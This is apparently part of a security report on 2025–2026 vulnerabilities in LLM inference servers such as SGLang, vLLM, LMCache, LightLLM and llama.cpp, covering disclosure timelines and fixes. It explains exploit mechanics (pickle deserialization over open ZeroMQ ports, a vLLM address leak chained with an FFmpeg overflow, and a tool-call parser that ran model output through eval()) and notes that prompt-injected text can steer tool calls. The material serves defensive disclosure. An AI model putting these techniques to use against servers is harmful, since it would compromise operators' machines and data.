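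The greeting identifies only the ZeroMQ protocol, not the application using it. Plenty of software besides model servers uses ZeroMQ, including the notebook program Jupyter. Many ZeroMQ programs aren't written in Python and so don't use pickle. Oligo's TorchServe search was better evidence because it looked for an error message specific to TorchServe's management API. For ShadowMQ, Oligo doesn't explain how it recognised the inference servers or how many it found.

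The search would also have missed some vulnerable machines. For CVE-2025-30165, it could find the primary, whose socket accepts connections, but not the secondaries that unpickle the messages. It would not find PyNcclPipe either, since that service doesn't use ZeroMQ. The figure of "thousands" is therefore good evidence that people leave ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, but very weak evidence of how many model servers an attacker could take over with a malicious pickle.

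A better count would be hard to make. A scanner could look for other signs of a model server at the same address, such as vLLM's web API, but this would not show how the server decodes its internal messages. The direct test, sending a pickle to see whether its function runs, would mean running code on a stranger's machine.

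## Open internal sockets in SGLang, LMCache and llama.cpp in 2026

In 2026 researchers reported critical flaws in the internal connections of at least six open-source inference projects. Five decoded messages with pickle, a mistake that Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* had already described in other servers. llama.cpp did not use pickle, but an attacker who could reach its internal port might still have been able to take over the machine.

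### SGLang's image-generation server

SGLang has included an image-generation module since version 0.5.5, released in November 2025. The module has its own launch command, which also starts a broker, a background task that accepts jobs from other programs and passes them to the scheduler. The cloud security company Orca Security found that the broker unpickled every message it received without checking who sent it. The flaw is CVE-2026-3059, with a score of 9.8.

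The broker listens on the port one above the server's HTTP port, so with SGLang's default HTTP port of 30000, it uses 30001. An attacker who knows the HTTP port can easily guess the broker's. An operator who exposes port 30000 to users has little reason to suspect that another port is open.

SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it and always bound the broker to all interfaces. Operators therefore couldn't close the port through SGLang's configuration and needed a firewall instead.

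CVE-2026-3060 is the same mistake in SGLang's disaggregation module, which can run a model's encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers) separately from the rest of the model. If the operator chooses ZeroMQ to transfer data between the two, SGLang opens a socket on all interfaces and unpickles whatever arrives. A different group of developers maintains this code.

The flaws affect only servers on which operators have turned on the image-generation or disaggregation feature, not those that handle only text. The 9.8 scores are based on the relevant feature being on. SGLang's figure of 400,000 GPUs therefore doesn't show how many machines were vulnerable, and Orca did not estimate the number. Orca wrote working exploits for both flaws but knew of no real attacks when it published.

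### Five weeks without an answer

Igor Stepansky of Orca reported the flaws on 4 February 2026 to SGLang's maintainers through GitHub and to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between researchers and software developers. CERT/CC wrote to the maintainers on 17 February and planned to ask CISA for help. In early March, Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC wrote a patch and submitted it to the project, but the maintainers did not respond to the report, CERT/CC's message or the patch.

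Orca published its findings on 11 March, 35 days after the first report and about two weeks before the disclosure date that CERT/CC had confirmed. Orca's timeline does not explain the earlier date. CERT/CC published a day after Orca. A security company called Antiproof had also found the broker and reported it to the maintainers on 10 March.

Orca's post included the main part of its attack code when no fix existed. The code gave attackers little, since Python's documentation contains a harmless version of the same trick. The broker's port number and the ignored setting were more useful to attackers, but operators needed to know both to protect their servers.

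According to BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution*, SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's earlier report of this kind of flaw. But Orca counted more than 20 places where their code still used pickle to decode data.

Cullen found one of these, CVE-2026-3989, while handling the case. SGLang can save recent requests to a file when it crashes, and a separate script replays them so an engineer can look for the cause. The script unpickles the file without checking it. An attacker would have to get a malicious file into the crash folder or persuade an engineer to open one, so the flaw scored 7.8. Cullen's test file ran its code and then returned a valid, empty record, so the script carried on normally and an engineer might not have noticed anything.

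### Why the proposed patch needed the localhost binding

Cullen's patch bound the broker to 127.0.0.1 unless the operator chose another address, and switched the messages to msgpack. Some parts of SGLang still sent pickles, so the patched broker would try msgpack first and fall back to pickle if that failed.

The switch to msgpack alone would not have stopped Orca's original attack. The broker would have tried to read the attacker's pickle as msgpack, failed, and then unpickled it.

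The localhost binding stopped outsiders from connecting to the broker. A program already running on the machine could still have sent a pickle, which Orca considered acceptable for a temporary fix. But an operator who bound the broker to a network address, perhaps to submit jobs from another machine, would have exposed the fallback again.

### What release 0.5.10 changed

SGLang fixed the flaws differently. On 19 March, a contributor's pull request, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026), proposed changing how SGLang decodes pickles. Its title refers only to the flaw in the crash script, but its description also covers the broker and the disaggregation module. A maintainer merged the change on 27 March, 16 days after Orca's post, whereas the private reports had gone more than 32 days without result.

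CERT/CC updated its note on 7 April to say that version 0.5.10 addresses the vulnerabilities. Judging by its name, SafeUnpickler is probably the partial defence that Python's documentation describes, a decoder that allows only listed functions and classes. If so, its strength depends on what is on the list.

It is unclear whether 0.5.10 also closed the broker's port. CERT/CC doesn't mention a change to the broker's address, and it still advises operators not to expose SGLang's ZeroMQ sockets to untrusted networks. Anyone running the image-generation server should still check which address the broker uses after updating.

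### The scheduler's socket

Orca had noticed that another part of the image-generation module exchanged pickled data with the scheduler, but gave this a lower priority because it considered the scheduler's socket internal. Antiproof found that the socket was often not internal in practice and reported the flaw as CVE-2026-7301.

Unlike the broker, the scheduler uses the address that the operator sets with the `--host` option. The default, 127.0.0.1, is safe. But operators also use this option to let other machines reach the HTTP API, and SGLang's official installation guide sets it to 0.0.0.0 in every serving example. An operator who follows the guide opens the scheduler's socket along with the API. SGLang's Docker Compose file, a ready-made container configuration, also connects the container directly to the host machine's network.

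Antiproof reported two more flaws at the same time, both in SGLang's public API, so a firewall around the internal ports would stop neither. In CVE-2026-7302, the server doesn't check the name of an uploaded image, so a client can use ".." to write a file elsewhere on the machine. CVE-2026-7304 involves an optional feature that lets clients send their own code, serialized with dill (an extended version of pickle), to adjust how the model chooses tokens. The feature is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving the popular models DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

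| SGLang flaw | Where it is | When a server is vulnerable | Score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3059 | Image-generation broker | Image generation on | 9.8 | 0.5.10 |
| CVE-2026-3060 | Disaggregation module | ZeroMQ transfer on | 9.8 | 0.5.10 |
| CVE-2026-3989 | Crash replay script | An engineer opens a malicious file | 7.8 | 0.5.10 |
| CVE-2026-7301 | Image-generation scheduler | Image generation on, `--host` set to 0.0.0.0 | 9.8 | None by 15 May 2026 |
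| CVE-2026-7302 | Image and video uploads | Image generation on | 9.1 | None by 15 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-7304 | Text-generation endpoint | Custom code feature on | 9.8 | None by 15 May 2026 |

The last three scores are Antiproof's own. The maintainers had not replied to Antiproof or CERT/CC by 15 May, when CERT/CC published these flaws. Antiproof lists all versions from 0.5.5 onward as vulnerable to CVE-2026-7301, which would include 0.5.10, but it sent its report before 0.5.10 came out and does not describe testing it.

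### LMCache used msgpack, with one exception

LMCache is open-source software that stores KV caches for inference engines such as vLLM. In multiprocess mode it runs as a separate server, and the engines' worker processes connect to it through a ZeroMQ socket, on port 5555 by default. The messages use msgpack, the format that Modular and vLLM had adopted as a safer alternative to pickle.

On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog announced that a single message to this socket could run commands on the server. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) credits the discovery to JFrog's Yuval Moravchick. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, had been in LMCache for a year, since version 0.3.9.

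The msgpack format covers numbers, text, lists and similar data. For other data, a program can define a numbered extension type and supply its own function to decode it. vuln.today's *Lmcache* explains that LMCache decoded extension type 1 with pickle. An attacker only had to label a pickle as type 1 and put it inside an ordinary msgpack message. LMCache decoded the pickle while reading the message, before checking what kind of request it had received.

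vLLM's V1 engine rejects pickles inside msgpack messages by default, but LMCache accepted them.

LMCache's main protection was that its multiprocess server listens only on localhost by default. When LMCache runs inside a single vLLM process, it doesn't open the port. But operators who want several machines to share one cache have to use an address that those machines can reach. LMCache's example file for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, bound the server to all interfaces. The project's official container images also ran LMCache as root, so an attacker's commands would have run as root.

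A fix arrived in version 0.5.6 on 16 October, nine days after JFrog went public. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), this version removes pickle and accepts only a fixed list of message types. The developers also changed the example deployments to use localhost and stopped running the containers as root. Because the new version changes the message format, operators will probably have to update the server and its workers together.

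OffSeq classifies the flaw as missing authentication but doesn't list authentication among the changes. If the developers didn't add it, a stranger who reaches port 5555 on an updated server can no longer send a pickle but may still be able to send valid cache commands.

### LightLLM and two similar cases

LightLLM, a language model server from the ModelTC group, had two flaws of this kind in 2026. Its internal components connect through WebSockets, which keep an HTTP connection open so both sides can send messages at any time. Lutra Security's *LightLLM <= 1.1.0 PD Mode Unsafe Deserialization RCE* (2026) describes the first flaw, CVE-2026-26220, which was published in February. In disaggregated serving, LightLLM's master node unpickled messages from anyone who could connect.

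The second, CVE-2026-90919, followed in September. It is in the Config Server's /visual_register endpoint, which is presumably where image-processing servers register. The endpoint requires no login and unpickles the first message it receives. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) lists every version up to 1.2.0 as affected and names no fixed version, so operators should assume that the flaw remains and block outside access to the Config Server.

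Both LightLLM flaws score 9.3 under CVSS 4.0, which uses a different formula from CVSS 3.1. A flaw that would score 9.8 under 3.1 often scores 9.3 under 4.0, so the lower score doesn't mean LightLLM's flaws are less serious than SGLang's.

Two other projects made the same mistake with ZeroMQ. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes a scheduler socket in the inference engine KTransformers that was open on all interfaces and unpickled its messages. LMDeploy checked that incoming messages were of the expected type, but only after unpickling them, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*.

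### llama.cpp and the unchecked copy

llama.cpp is an engine written in C and C++ that many people use to run language models on their own computers. It includes an optional RPC server, which lets one machine use the processors and memory of others. RPC stands for remote procedure call, meaning that a program on one machine asks a program on another to carry out an operation. The server listens on port 50052 and has no login.

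The operations work on tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model's weights and intermediate results. A client can ask the server to copy one tensor over another, and the server should check that the destination lies inside memory set aside for the purpose. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped this check if the destination tensor had zero elements. The programmer may have assumed that an empty tensor needs no memory, but the server still copied the data to an address the client had supplied.

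To exploit this, an attacker needs to know where things are in the server's memory. Operating systems normally randomize these locations to make such attacks harder, but the RPC server has a command that gives the attacker the address of a block of memory. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) reproduces the official description, which lists a crash and code execution as possible results.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, disclosed the flaw on 26 November, two days after the fix came out in build b12658. No working attack was public at the time, but code execution is more plausible here than for the stack overflow that Trail of Bits found in Triton, because the attacker can choose where the server writes. Only operators who ran the RPC server on builds b11450 to b12657 were vulnerable.

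The same component had a similar flaw earlier in the year. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, the RPC server skipped all its memory checks if a particular tensor field was zero, which let an attacker read and write any part of the program's memory. The developers fixed this in build b8492 by rejecting such tensors. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) reports that the same function still did not check two other fields, a flaw published in August. The GitHub issue that reported this flaw closed automatically for inactivity. Faisal counts the November flaw as the third critical one in the RPC server in about five weeks.

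llama.cpp's developers had warned operators clearly. Their documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and says never to run it on an open network, and operators have to start it separately. This makes exposure much more the operator's responsibility than it was with SGLang's broker, which opened a port automatically and ignored the setting that should have closed it.

But llama.cpp also shows that replacing pickle is not enough to make an open internal socket safe. Decoding one of its messages produces only numbers and cannot call a function. The danger came from how the server used those numbers. It would have been just as vulnerable if the same zero and memory address had arrived as JSON or msgpack.

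### Commands that need no decoding flaw

Some internal services are dangerous even if they decode every message safely and have no memory errors, because their ordinary commands are powerful. On the day JFrog announced the pickle flaw, vuln.today listed four more vulnerabilities in LMCache, all in services that use plain HTTP and require no login:

- CVE-2026-107204 is in an endpoint that runs scripts. It restricts what a script can do, but an attacker can get around the restriction and run operating-system commands.
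- CVE-2026-107206 is in the management server, which listened on all interfaces by default. A stranger could read the process's environment variables, including any credentials in them, or delete cached data.
- CVE-2026-107205 lets a stranger remove servers from a group of LMCache machines and change their storage limits.
- CVE-2026-107207 is an SSRF flaw in the monitoring service. An attacker can add an internal address to the list of permitted destinations and then read the replies.

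The evidence for these is weaker than for the pickle flaw. They probably come from a set of reports that one GitHub user opened the day before. In some of those reports, the user also alleges that strangers can read different tenants' cached data. The Hacker News noted that LMCache's maintainers had not confirmed any of the reports. But the maintainers had already made the management server listen only on localhost in test versions of 0.5.6, which suggests they considered the old default unsafe.

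Removing pickle from LMCache does not fix these four flaws. A firewall helps, but as JFrog pointed out about port 5555, any machine it still lets through can run code on the server. In a shared cache, that includes every machine that uses the cache, so an attacker who takes over one of them can attack the cache server. To prevent this, LMCache would need to authenticate each machine and limit what it can do after that, since a worker needs to store and fetch cached data but not to run scripts on the server.

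## Attacks carried in ordinary requests to vLLM

A firewall can block outside access to a model server's internal sockets and management API, but the port that customers use has to stay open. vLLM must decode the images, videos and other data sent to that port before the model can respond, so any flaw in a decoder is exposed to every customer.

Between August 2025 and February 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed serious flaws in how the server handled videos, prompt embeddings (text a client has already converted into numbers) and the model's replies.

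### An error message that revealed an address

CVE-2026-22778, disclosed on 2 February 2026 with a severity score of 9.8, could let a stranger run commands on the server by sending it a link to a video. The attack combined a leak in vLLM with a memory error in a video decoder.

Attacks on a program's memory often end by making the program call a function the attacker chose. A popular choice is `system()`, which runs an operating-system command and belongs to libc, the standard C library that almost every Linux program loads. The attacker needs to know where `system()` is in memory. Operating systems make this hard with address space layout randomization (ASLR), which puts libc and the program's other parts at random locations each time the program starts. The attacker then has to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

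OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, puts the number of possible guesses at about 4 billion. But vLLM gave attackers a large hint. It opened pictures with PIL, a Python image library, and when a client sent bytes that were not a valid picture, PIL raised an error like this:

```
cannot identify image file <_io.BytesIO object at 0x7a95e299e750>
```

vLLM sent this message back to the client. The number at the end is the memory address of the object that held the uploaded bytes. It is not the address of `system()`, but according to the advisory it lies about 10.33 GB before libc, which leaves only about eight guesses. Four billion is roughly 2³² and eight is 2³, so one error message removed 29 of the 32 bits of randomness.

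An attacker with a one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly would need eight attempts on average, even if every wrong guess crashed the server and the addresses changed at each restart, because the restarted server would leak its new address too. An error message in Triton caused a similar problem by revealing the name of a memory region.

### A picture too large for its buffer

vLLM passes videos to OpenCV, an image and video library that includes its own copy of the decoder FFmpeg. That copy, from the 5.1 series, made a mistake with JPEG2000, an image format that can also supply the frames of a video.

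A JPEG2000 frame can store brightness and colour separately. The brightness plane has a value for every pixel. Each of the two colour planes has half the width and half the height, because people notice less detail in colour. For a frame of 150 × 64 pixels, the sizes are:

Brightness plane = 150 × 64 = 9,600 bytes

Each colour plane = 75 × 32 = 2,400 bytes

The file also contains a small table that tells the decoder which data belongs in which plane. An attacker can edit the table so that the brightness data goes into a colour plane. FFmpeg followed the table without comparing the sizes, and so wrote 9,600 bytes into a space meant for 2,400:

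Overflow = 9,600 − 2,400 = 7,200 bytes

The overflow is always three quarters of the number of pixels, so an attacker can set its size by changing the dimensions of the picture. (The advisory describes this growth as exponential, but it is only proportional to the picture's area.)

The extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. In the advisory's example, this is a record containing the address of a function that FFmpeg calls when it no longer needs a buffer. The attacker replaces that address with the address of `system()`, which the leak helps them find, and adds a command for it to run. When FFmpeg releases the buffer, it runs the command instead. What follows the buffer depends on the build and on how the program allocates memory, so an attack tuned for one installation might only crash another.

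The FFmpeg flaw was public almost five months before vLLM's advisory. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951* dates the disclosure to 8 September 2025 and lists versions before 8.0 as vulnerable. Updating FFmpeg on the machine itself would not have replaced the old copy inside OpenCV.

On its own, the overflow had seemed less serious. NVD's *CVE-2025-9951 Detail* shows a score of 7.2 from Google, which assumed a difficult attack by someone with an account. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) includes CISA's assessment that attackers could not easily automate the attack and would gain only partial control. CISA judged that attackers could automate the vLLM chain and would gain total control. The same overflow was more serious in vLLM because vLLM supplied the missing address and would decode a video from any link a client sent.

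### Which servers were exposed

The full attack worked only on servers running vLLM 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 with a model that accepts video. A server for a text-only model was safe from this attack. A server whose model accepted images but not video would presumably have leaked the address without giving the attacker a way to use it.

The title of OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* is misleading. The only figure behind it is vLLM's three million downloads a month, which is not a count of servers, let alone of servers that handle video. OX, which sells security software, does explain that the flaw affects organisations that let users send input to a video model, but it doesn't estimate how many there are.

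vLLM requires no login by default, so a stranger who could reach an affected server could attack it. Setting an API key didn't prevent this, because the key does not cover the /invocations path. The advisory sometimes writes this path as /v1/invocations, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5710* (2026) tells operators who can't update to restrict that address. The security guide from vLLM lists the unprotected path without the "/v1", so an operator who blocked only the longer version could have left the real one open.

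vLLM's developers recommend a list of permitted media domains to protect against SSRF. Such a list could also have blocked a video on the attacker's website, but it is probably not a complete defence, because vLLM also accepts media embedded in the request itself. OX suggested that operators who could not update should switch off their video models.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* page lists no workaround that meets the company's standards. The flaw affected Red Hat's AI Inference Server, Enterprise Linux AI and OpenShift AI, which all include vLLM. Red Hat added further updates for the flaw on 29 June 2026, according to NVD's change history, so customers who rely on packaged versions may have waited much longer for a fix than those who install vLLM directly.

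### Has anyone published a working attack?

Nobody appears to have published a working version of the full chain. The advisory explains each stage and lists the contents of the altered table, but it includes no finished exploit or record of a command running on a server. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) includes a CISA note, dated the day after disclosure, that reports no exploitation.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a page from a service that tracks attack code, links to no exploit either. It gives a statistical estimate of about a 1% chance of attack within 30 days. Positive Technologies labels its entry "Exploit" but doesn't link to one. It credits the discovery to someone using the name Dan-Sec-Ops.

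This is only mildly reassuring for operators who have not updated. According to CISA's assessment of the FFmpeg flaw, a proof of concept exists for the overflow, and a skilled attacker could learn from the advisory how to combine it with the leak. The attacker would still have to work out the target's memory layout, which is often the hardest part.

### The leak returned

vLLM's developers fixed both halves of the chain in version 0.14.1. They updated OpenCV, and they added a function that removes memory addresses from error messages before vLLM sends them to a client. The first half of this fix turned out to be solid as far as anyone has reported, but the second had gaps.

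OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) describes how the security researcher Kai Aizen found the same address leaking from newer parts of vLLM. The developers had written the cleaning function on 9 January 2026 and applied it to the endpoints that imitate OpenAI's API. Six days later they added code for an endpoint that imitates Anthropic's API, but this code returned error messages without cleaning them. They repeated the mistake in March, in an endpoint that counts tokens, and in May, in one for live speech recognition. By 26 May Aizen had identified five such places in the code.

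vLLM also had a general error handler that cleaned any message that reached it. But the Anthropic-style endpoints caught errors themselves and wrote their own replies, so the general handler never saw those errors. The speech endpoint uses a WebSocket connection, which bypasses the handler altogether. Aizen suggested filtering every outgoing error message in one place, so that a developer who adds an endpoint doesn't have to remember to do it.

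The leak lasted through version 0.23.0. Its severity score of 5.3 is reasonable because a leaked address is useless without a second flaw, and the OpenCV update had already fixed the known one. But new flaws keep turning up in decoders as large as FFmpeg. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXSADDFE* (2026) covers another serious heap overflow in FFmpeg, which the maintainers patched on 19 May 2026, while vLLM was still leaking addresses. There is no evidence that a request to vLLM could have triggered that overflow.

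### Prompt embeddings and a PyTorch default

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. vLLM lets clients compute embeddings themselves and send them in place of text. They arrive as a serialized tensor, which vLLM unpacks with PyTorch's `torch.load()`. vLLM used the function's restricted mode, which blocks the code execution that makes pickle dangerous, but CVE-2025-62164 involved the numbers inside the tensor instead.

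PyTorch can store a tensor whose entries are mostly zero in "sparse" form, which lists only the nonzero values and their positions. A tensor with a million entries might need only three values and three positions. To expand it, PyTorch reserves memory for all million entries and writes each value at its listed position. If the list contains position 5,000,000, PyTorch writes far outside the reserved memory unless something checks the position first.

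vLLM expanded clients' tensors without this check. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026), anyone with access to the completions endpoint could crash the server this way and might be able to run code on it. The advisory credits Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team, and does not describe a successful takeover. Code execution is plausible, since the attacker controls both the value and where it goes, but the published evidence supports only a crash. The flaw has a score of 8.8.

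#### Did PyTorch cause it?

The advisory attributes the vulnerability to a change in PyTorch 2.8.0 that turned the checks off by default. A follow-up from vLLM's developers, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), states instead that the checks have been off by default since around version 2.0.

Both dates have some basis. The PyTorch 2.2 documentation for *torch.sparse.check_sparse_tensor_invariants* already describes the checks as off by default for programs that create sparse tensors. But the 2.8.0 release notes include an entry about skipping validation "when loading sparse Tensors from external storage", which implies that earlier versions did validate tensors loaded this way. The first advisory is therefore right about the change that mattered to vLLM, although it describes it too broadly.

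PyTorch's developers listed this change under "Performance" in release notes with hundreds of entries. TorchServe's documentation also listed its permitted download addresses under performance. vLLM's developers could easily have missed the PyTorch entry, and their code would have become unsafe without anyone editing it. But they were also relying on PyTorch to check untrusted data by default. PyTorch has a setting that turns the checks on, and using it from the start would have protected vLLM from the change.

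#### A fix that switched the feature off

Version 0.11.1 made prompt embeddings optional and off by default. This protected most operators but left the faulty code in place for anyone who turned the feature on. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check on positions. NVD tracks the incomplete fix separately as *CVE-2026-56340*, which lists all versions from 0.10.2 up to 0.13.0 as vulnerable. An operator who used prompt embeddings and upgraded only to 0.11.1, which the first advisory listed as fixed, would have remained exposed.

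A sparse tensor can do harm even when all its positions are valid. The client declares the tensor's full size, so a few hundred bytes can expand into hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM now calculates the expanded size first and by default rejects anything over 2 GiB.

### Running the model's words as Python

Many applications let a language model use tools. For example, if a user asks about the weather in Oslo, the model might write a request to call a function named `get_weather` with the city set to "Oslo". A tool-call parser in vLLM turns this text into structured data that the application can act on. Different models use different formats for these requests, so vLLM has several parsers.

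vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, had to work out the type of each argument in a tool call, such as a number, text or a list. Miggo's *CVE-2025-9141* explains that if an argument matched no standard type and was not valid JSON, the parser passed it to `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code. An attacker could ask the model to call a tool with a Python command as the argument, and vLLM would run the command while parsing it.

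A model's output is therefore untrusted input too, because anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output. That may include anyone who wrote a web page or document included in the prompt, as well as the user.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) gives three conditions for the attack. The operator must have turned on automatic tool calling and chosen the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the tool's definition must omit the argument's type or give an unrecognised one. The last condition gives little protection if clients can reach vLLM directly, since they normally send the tool definitions with the prompt. It helps more if users can only type into a chatbot whose developers wrote the definitions.

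Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* reports that the developers added the parser in July 2025 and published a fix on 20 August, the day they disclosed the flaw. Only versions from 0.10.0 until the fix in 0.10.1.1 were vulnerable.

The tool-call flaw scored 8.8 because the analyst assumed that the attacker had an account. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* likewise rates it "important" instead of "critical" because an attacker needs valid credentials. This is hard to reconcile with the 9.8 for the video flaw, where the analyst assumed no account because vLLM doesn't require a login by default. Assuming no account would raise both the tool-call flaw and the prompt embedding flaw from 8.8 to 9.8.

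GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company X41 found while auditing vLLM's source code. It let people use the OpenAI-style API without an API key, even if the operator had set one. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) attributes the flaw to the web software that vLLM is built on, and lists versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0 as affected.

### Requests that crash or overload the server

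Denial-of-service flaws are more common in vLLM than flaws that might allow a takeover, and they need much less skill to exploit. Most come from a missing limit or an input of an unexpected shape:

- **Wrongly shaped embeddings.** OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) covers embeddings for pictures or other media that crashed the engine because vLLM checked how many dimensions they had but not the size of each. The change that switched off prompt embeddings in 0.11.1 also resolved this.
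- **A tiny picture.** An image of a single pixel could shut down a server running an Idefics3 vision model, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22773*. Version 0.12.0 fixed it.
- **Too many answers.** A client can ask for several answers to one prompt. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-34756* (2026) explains that vLLM set no maximum, so one request for an enormous number filled the server's memory before the scheduler received it. Version 0.19.0 added a limit.
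- **Too many video frames.** vLLM normally takes 32 frames from a video, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026) describes a format in which a client could send any number of separate JPEG frames. This too was fixed in 0.19.0.
- **Embeddings without text.** On some models, a request that contained only prompt embeddings crashed the engine core, as Red Hat (2026) recorded in July. Version 0.24.0 fixed it.
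- **Too many prompts, or a slow search pattern.** The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a flaw that let one request contain an unlimited number of prompts. NixOS also lists one in which a client could supply a text pattern so slow to process that it tied up a processor core. Version 0.26.0 fixed both.

The slow-pattern flaw also resulted from an incomplete repair. The developers had added a time limit for such patterns elsewhere in vLLM but missed one of the components that process them.

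Some of the new limits are also high. By default, vLLM still lets a client request up to 16,384 answers to one prompt. Its developers suggest lowering this limit to something like 64 or 128 on a public server, and limiting how many requests each client can send.

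## vLLM's setting against model-supplied code, and how it failed

The trust_remote_code setting is supposed to protect vLLM from malicious models. When it is off, vLLM should not run Python code that comes with a model. Between December 2025 and June 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed three flaws that bypassed this setting and a fourth that disabled a related check on model configuration files.

### Why some models come with code

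To run a model, a program needs both the weights and code that describes the model's layers and the calculations in each one. vLLM and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, already include that code for well-known designs. A research group that wants to publish a new design before either project supports it can upload its own Python files with the weights.

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains how a program finds these files. The model's configuration file, config.json, can contain an entry called auto_map, which tells the program which Python class to use for each part of the model. An entry might look like this:

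```
"auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "example-lab/vision--configuration.VisionConfig"
}
```

The text before the double hyphen names a repository on Hugging Face, and the text after it names the class. The repository doesn't have to be the one that contains the configuration file.

To find a class, Python has to import the file that defines it, and importing a file runs the statements in it. An attacker's code can therefore run even if the program never uses the class.

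Transformers keeps trust_remote_code off by default, and Hugging Face tells users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. Hugging Face's *Loading models* adds that the site scans every repository for malware but users should still be careful. In 2023, Oligo's researchers uploaded a malicious YAML file and found that the site did not scan it.

With the setting off, an operator expects a model that needs its own code to fail with an error, and any other model to use code already installed. If the weights are also in the safetensors format, which cannot contain code, the operator can reasonably treat a model from an unknown source as plain data. NVIDIA's defence of Triton, that running a model's code is part of the design, doesn't apply here, because vLLM gives operators a way to refuse that code.

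### Code from a second repository

CVE-2025-66448 became public on 1 December 2025, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025). The vulnerability was in the code that reads the configuration of Nemotron Nano VL, an NVIDIA model that handles images and text. Part of that configuration describes the component that processes images, and vLLM required this part to have an auto_map entry. vLLM split the entry at the double hyphen into a repository and a class, downloaded the class and created an object from it, all without checking trust_remote_code.

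OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config* describes an attack that uses two repositories. The first looks harmless, but its configuration points to the second, which contains the malicious code. An engineer who searched the first repository for Python files might find none.

Hugging Face recommends loading a custom model from a specific revision, so that its author can't change the code later. That would have given little protection here, because vLLM's call specified the class and the second repository but no revision. An attacker could apparently have put harmless code in that repository at first and replaced it once people trusted the model.

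### Any model with an auto_map

vLLM's developers fixed the Nemotron flaw in version 0.11.1, but vLLM also read auto_map in a more general part of its code. When it works out which class should run a model, it goes through the auto_map entries in the configuration. OSV's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* (2026) explains that vLLM imported the code for each entry whether trust_remote_code was on or off. This flaw, which bugbunny.ai reported, is CVE-2026-22807.

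This flaw was easier to exploit because the attacker needed only one repository and did not have to imitate a Nemotron model. The attacker could also alter a model already stored in a local folder. The developers fixed the flaw in vLLM 0.14.0.

### Two files that always answered "true"

In version 0.14.0, the operator's `trust_remote_code` setting still had no effect in two places, which were in the files for NVIDIA's NemotronVL and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026). Both files call functions that check `trust_remote_code`, but the calls hardcoded it to `True`. One call builds NemotronVL's image component, and the other loads Kimi K2.5's image preprocessor. The flaw, CVE-2026-27893, became public on 26 March 2026.

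The programmers probably did this because these models need their own code to load. The advisory recommends passing on the operator's setting and showing a clear error if the model can't load without its code. Version 0.18.0 fixed the flaw.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes the flaw as mainly affecting deployments that load NemotronVL or Kimi K2.5 models. This could mislead operators who use neither, because vLLM chooses which model file to use from the configuration, which the attacker writes. A malicious model labelled as Kimi K2.5 should therefore trigger the flaw on a server that has never run the real one. An operator running the genuine model would have been in less danger, because the code that ran against their wishes would have been Moonshot's own unless someone had tampered with the repository.

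#### One flaw with two numbers

CVE-2026-4944 is almost certainly the same flaw as CVE-2026-27893. GCVE's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in vllm-project/vllm Bypasses User Security Control* (2026) names the same two files and the same fixed value, and also describes the flaw as left over from the two earlier ones. GitHub issued CVE-2026-27893. Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for reporting bugs, reserved CVE-2026-4944 on the day GitHub published CVE-2026-27893, and released its record on 28 May.

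The second record is less reliable. It misclassifies the flaw as a path traversal and lists every version up to "latest" as affected, although vLLM 0.18.0 had been the published fix for two months. A vulnerability scanner that relies on this record could flag a patched server as vulnerable.

Researchers can easily create such duplicates by reporting a flaw through two channels. Whoever found vLLM's next flaw of this kind reported it to huntr on 2 April, and also through GitHub because vLLM's security policy prefers that channel.

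### A check that Python can skip

CVE-2026-41523 affects cross-encoders and doesn't directly involve trust_remote_code. Cross-encoders are models that read two texts together and score how well they match, for example to rank search results. A cross-encoder's configuration can name an activation function, which turns the model's raw result into a score. vLLM was meant to accept only functions whose names begin with `torch.nn.modules.`, the prefix for PyTorch's own collection.

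vLLM enforced this setting with an assert statement. Programmers use assert to state something that should always be true, and Python stops with an error if it is false. But Python removes all assert statements when someone starts it in optimized mode, with the option `-O` or the environment variable `PYTHONOPTIMIZE=1`. In that mode, vLLM would import and call whatever the configuration named.

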